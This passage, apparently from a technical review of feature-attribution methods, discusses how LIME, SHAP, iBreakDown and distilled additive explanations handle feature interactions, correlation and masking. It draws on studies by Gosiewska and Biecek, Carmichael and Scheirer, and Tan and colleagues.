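Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may cause the disagreement between LIME and SHAP. But all three LIME scores have the opposite sign to SHAP's, so a reversed class label is also a plausible cause. Selbæk and Hammer ran into a similar problem in LIME's standard software, which in regression mode also stores a copy of the weights with the signs reversed.

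The remedy, iBreakDown, lets a pair of features enter the explanation as one item. It works in three steps:

1. Compute each feature's effect when it is added alone.
2. Compute the joint effect of each pair, beyond the two separate effects.
3. Sort the single and joint effects by size, and work down the list. Add each feature or pair to the explanation unless one of its features is already there.

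A pair can therefore enter only if its joint effect is at least as large as both separate effects. For the boy, age and class entered together and raised the survival probability by 53.5 points. The prediction was 55.6 points above average, which left only about 2 points for sex. Yet being male had lowered the probability by 19 points when sex entered first. Entering age and class as a pair avoids a misleading split between them, but a reader could conclude that sex hardly mattered.

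Redundancy causes a similar problem. In an OR model, each symptom's separate effect is exactly as large as the joint effect, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. If one symptom enters the explanation alone, the other gets zero attribution.

Gosiewska and Biecek applied iBreakDown to 50 predictions from each of four models on 28 classification datasets, 5,600 explanations in all. They report that about 71 per cent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their own tables add up to 36 per cent:

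| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one level (additive) | 15% |
| Boosted trees, two levels | 33% |
| Boosted trees, three levels | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

Even the lower figure indicates that sizeable joint effects are common, and the percentage rises with model complexity, as expected. But the criterion compares a joint effect only with the separate effects of the same two features, so a pair that barely affects the prediction counts as much as a pair that determines it. The percentage therefore does not measure the share of predictions in which an important feature scores near zero.

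The 15 per cent figure for additive models suggests that the method can raise false alarms. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these cases to correlation in the data. Correlation could explain them if the algorithm removed features conditionally, but it appears to set a feature to its value in x and average over the whole dataset. Under that rule, an additive function has no joint effects, however strongly its inputs are correlated.

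The output scale is a more likely cause. One-level boosted trees add up log-odds, and converting log-odds to probabilities can create a joint effect. If the log-odds are −6 + 3x₁ + 3x₂, the probability is 0.2 per cent with neither feature, 4.7 per cent with one and 50 per cent with both. Each feature alone adds about 4.5 points, and the joint effect accounts for the other 41. The output scale may not be the only cause, though. On a dataset of spam e-mail, each of iBreakDown's 50 explanations of the additive model contained at least four interactions, but its explanations of the three models that could learn interactions contained almost none.

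A simpler idea from the same work keeps the additive explanation and adds a bar showing how much each feature's contribution varies with the feature order. In the earlier example where x₁ has a SHAP value of zero, its contributions are 0.4 and −0.4, so a bar from −0.4 to 0.4 would show that the zero results from cancellation. For an additive function, the bars have no width under marginal removal, even if the inputs are correlated, but under conditional removal correlation can widen them even without interactions. The bars do not show which feature is responsible for the variation, but they require no pair scores.

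### Scores checked against known contributions

A more direct test is to explain a model whose parts are known. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 models by adding up random expressions, such as x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. The true contribution of each expression is its value. They compared these values with the scores from LIME, SHAP, partial dependence and two other methods, one of them a version of conditional SHAP.

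All five methods made larger errors as the models gained more features, more interactions, and more features per interaction. SHAP had the smallest errors overall. LIME failed to explain many of the models, and its results seemed to improve with more features only because it succeeded on the simpler models.

They also trained generalized additive models and neural networks with known additive parts on four real datasets. They measured error by cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of scores are proportional. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the three tabular datasets and 0.049 on images of handwritten digits. LIME's error ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

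The low errors for SHAP do not show that it avoids masking. Because a single SHAP score cannot be compared directly with an expression that uses two features, Carmichael and Scheirer group expressions that share features and compare only the totals. In the earlier model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, all three terms fall into one group. The features had a correlation of 0.3, which made the average output 0.6, and the output at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7 was −1.1. The SHAP scores of 0 and −1.7 add up to the difference of −1.7, so the explanation would count as perfect even though x₁ is completely masked.

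For every model in the test, exact marginal SHAP gives each group of interacting features the right total, because a feature's score for a sum of functions is the sum of its scores for each function. If SHAP's error grows with the number of interactions, the growth must therefore come from estimating the values with limited sampling. The experiment is good evidence that SHAP becomes harder to compute accurately for complex models, but it doesn't test how SHAP divides credit within a group.

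Correlation between features is a separate issue. Conditional SHAP takes it into account, but had errors of 0.11 to 0.21 on the real data where Carmichael and Scheirer ran it, much larger than ordinary SHAP's. They found this surprising. But they took the model's own terms as the correct answer, which favours marginal removal, so the result cannot settle which removal rule is better.

LIME can misstate feature contributions even in a model with no interactions or correlated inputs. The study computes a LIME contribution by multiplying the local slope by the feature's value. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, a line fitted closely around the input has a slope of 2, so the contribution is 2, although the true value is 1. The line's intercept of −1 makes up the difference. This error comes from curvature, and fitting a separate curve for each feature would correct it without joint terms.

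Carmichael and Scheirer also tested whether explanations that predict the model's output well have more accurate scores. The rank correlation between prediction quality and score accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1 across seven combinations of dataset and model. This range is uncertain because each correlation is based on only a handful of methods. It is still a reason to be careful with tests that rebuild predictions from the scores, since errors in two features' scores can cancel in the sum.

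### More accurate trees and more usable curves

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared additive explanations with decision trees, which can represent the interactions that additive explanations leave out. It compared their accuracy and how well people could use them. Both were global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all its inputs.

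Distillation, one of the methods tested, fits a surrogate model, called the student, to the black box's outputs. The student can be a decision tree or a set of curves, one per feature. Some experiments also added joint terms for pairs of features. Distilled curves were generally the most accurate additive explanations, partly because training a student minimizes its difference from the black box, while computing partial dependence or SHAP curves does not. Explanations that model interactions explicitly, such as trees, tended to be even more accurate.

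Additive methods can also produce different curves for the same interaction, even when each is correct by its own definition. For f = x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, partial dependence gives a flat curve for x₁. Averaging the output over real cases with a given x₁ gives a U-shaped curve, 0.9x₁², and the best-fitting additive student gives a U-shaped curve about half as steep. With independent features, all three curves would be flat.

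Tan and colleagues cite a study of simulated genetic data in which importance measures, including SHAP, identified the genes with the largest independent effects but disagreed about genes that acted through interactions. They also cite a study of hospital records in which the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed significantly after researchers moved main effects out of the interaction terms. The second study shows that adding interaction terms does not by itself make the single-feature curves trustworthy, because the same predictions can be divided between the curves and the interaction terms in different ways.

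In the user study, machine-learning practitioners were better able to use additive explanations than non-additive ones for various tasks, even though the additive ones were less accurate. People found large decision trees overwhelmingly complex and distrusted linear explanations because they seemed too simple. The additive curves had neither problem. Tan and colleagues conclude that non-additive explanations are not a panacea.

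The LIMEtree pilot and the anchors user study, by contrast, favoured non-additive explanations over linear ones. These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding because their additive explanations show a whole curve for each feature, while a linear explanation shows only one weight. The LIMEtree and anchors studies also differed from theirs in testing explanations of single predictions.

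Success in a user study does not show that an explanation is free of masking, because people can complete a task with additive curves if the task does not depend on an interaction the curves leave out. A tree can also match the black box closely while omitting one of two correlated features, so its higher accuracy does not show that it includes every important feature.

For an overview of a model, these findings favour starting with one curve per feature and adding joint terms only for the few pairs that most improve the match to the black box. This keeps most of the explanation in the form that practitioners used best. The match should be checked on inputs that break the correlations as well as on real data, because the product x₁x₂ can look almost perfectly additive when its features nearly always agree. An overview is not enough to explain a decision about one person, which may depend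 on a specific combination of features. A doctor who wants to know whether a flu prediction depends on both symptoms still has to see how it changes when each symptom is removed alone and when both are removed together.
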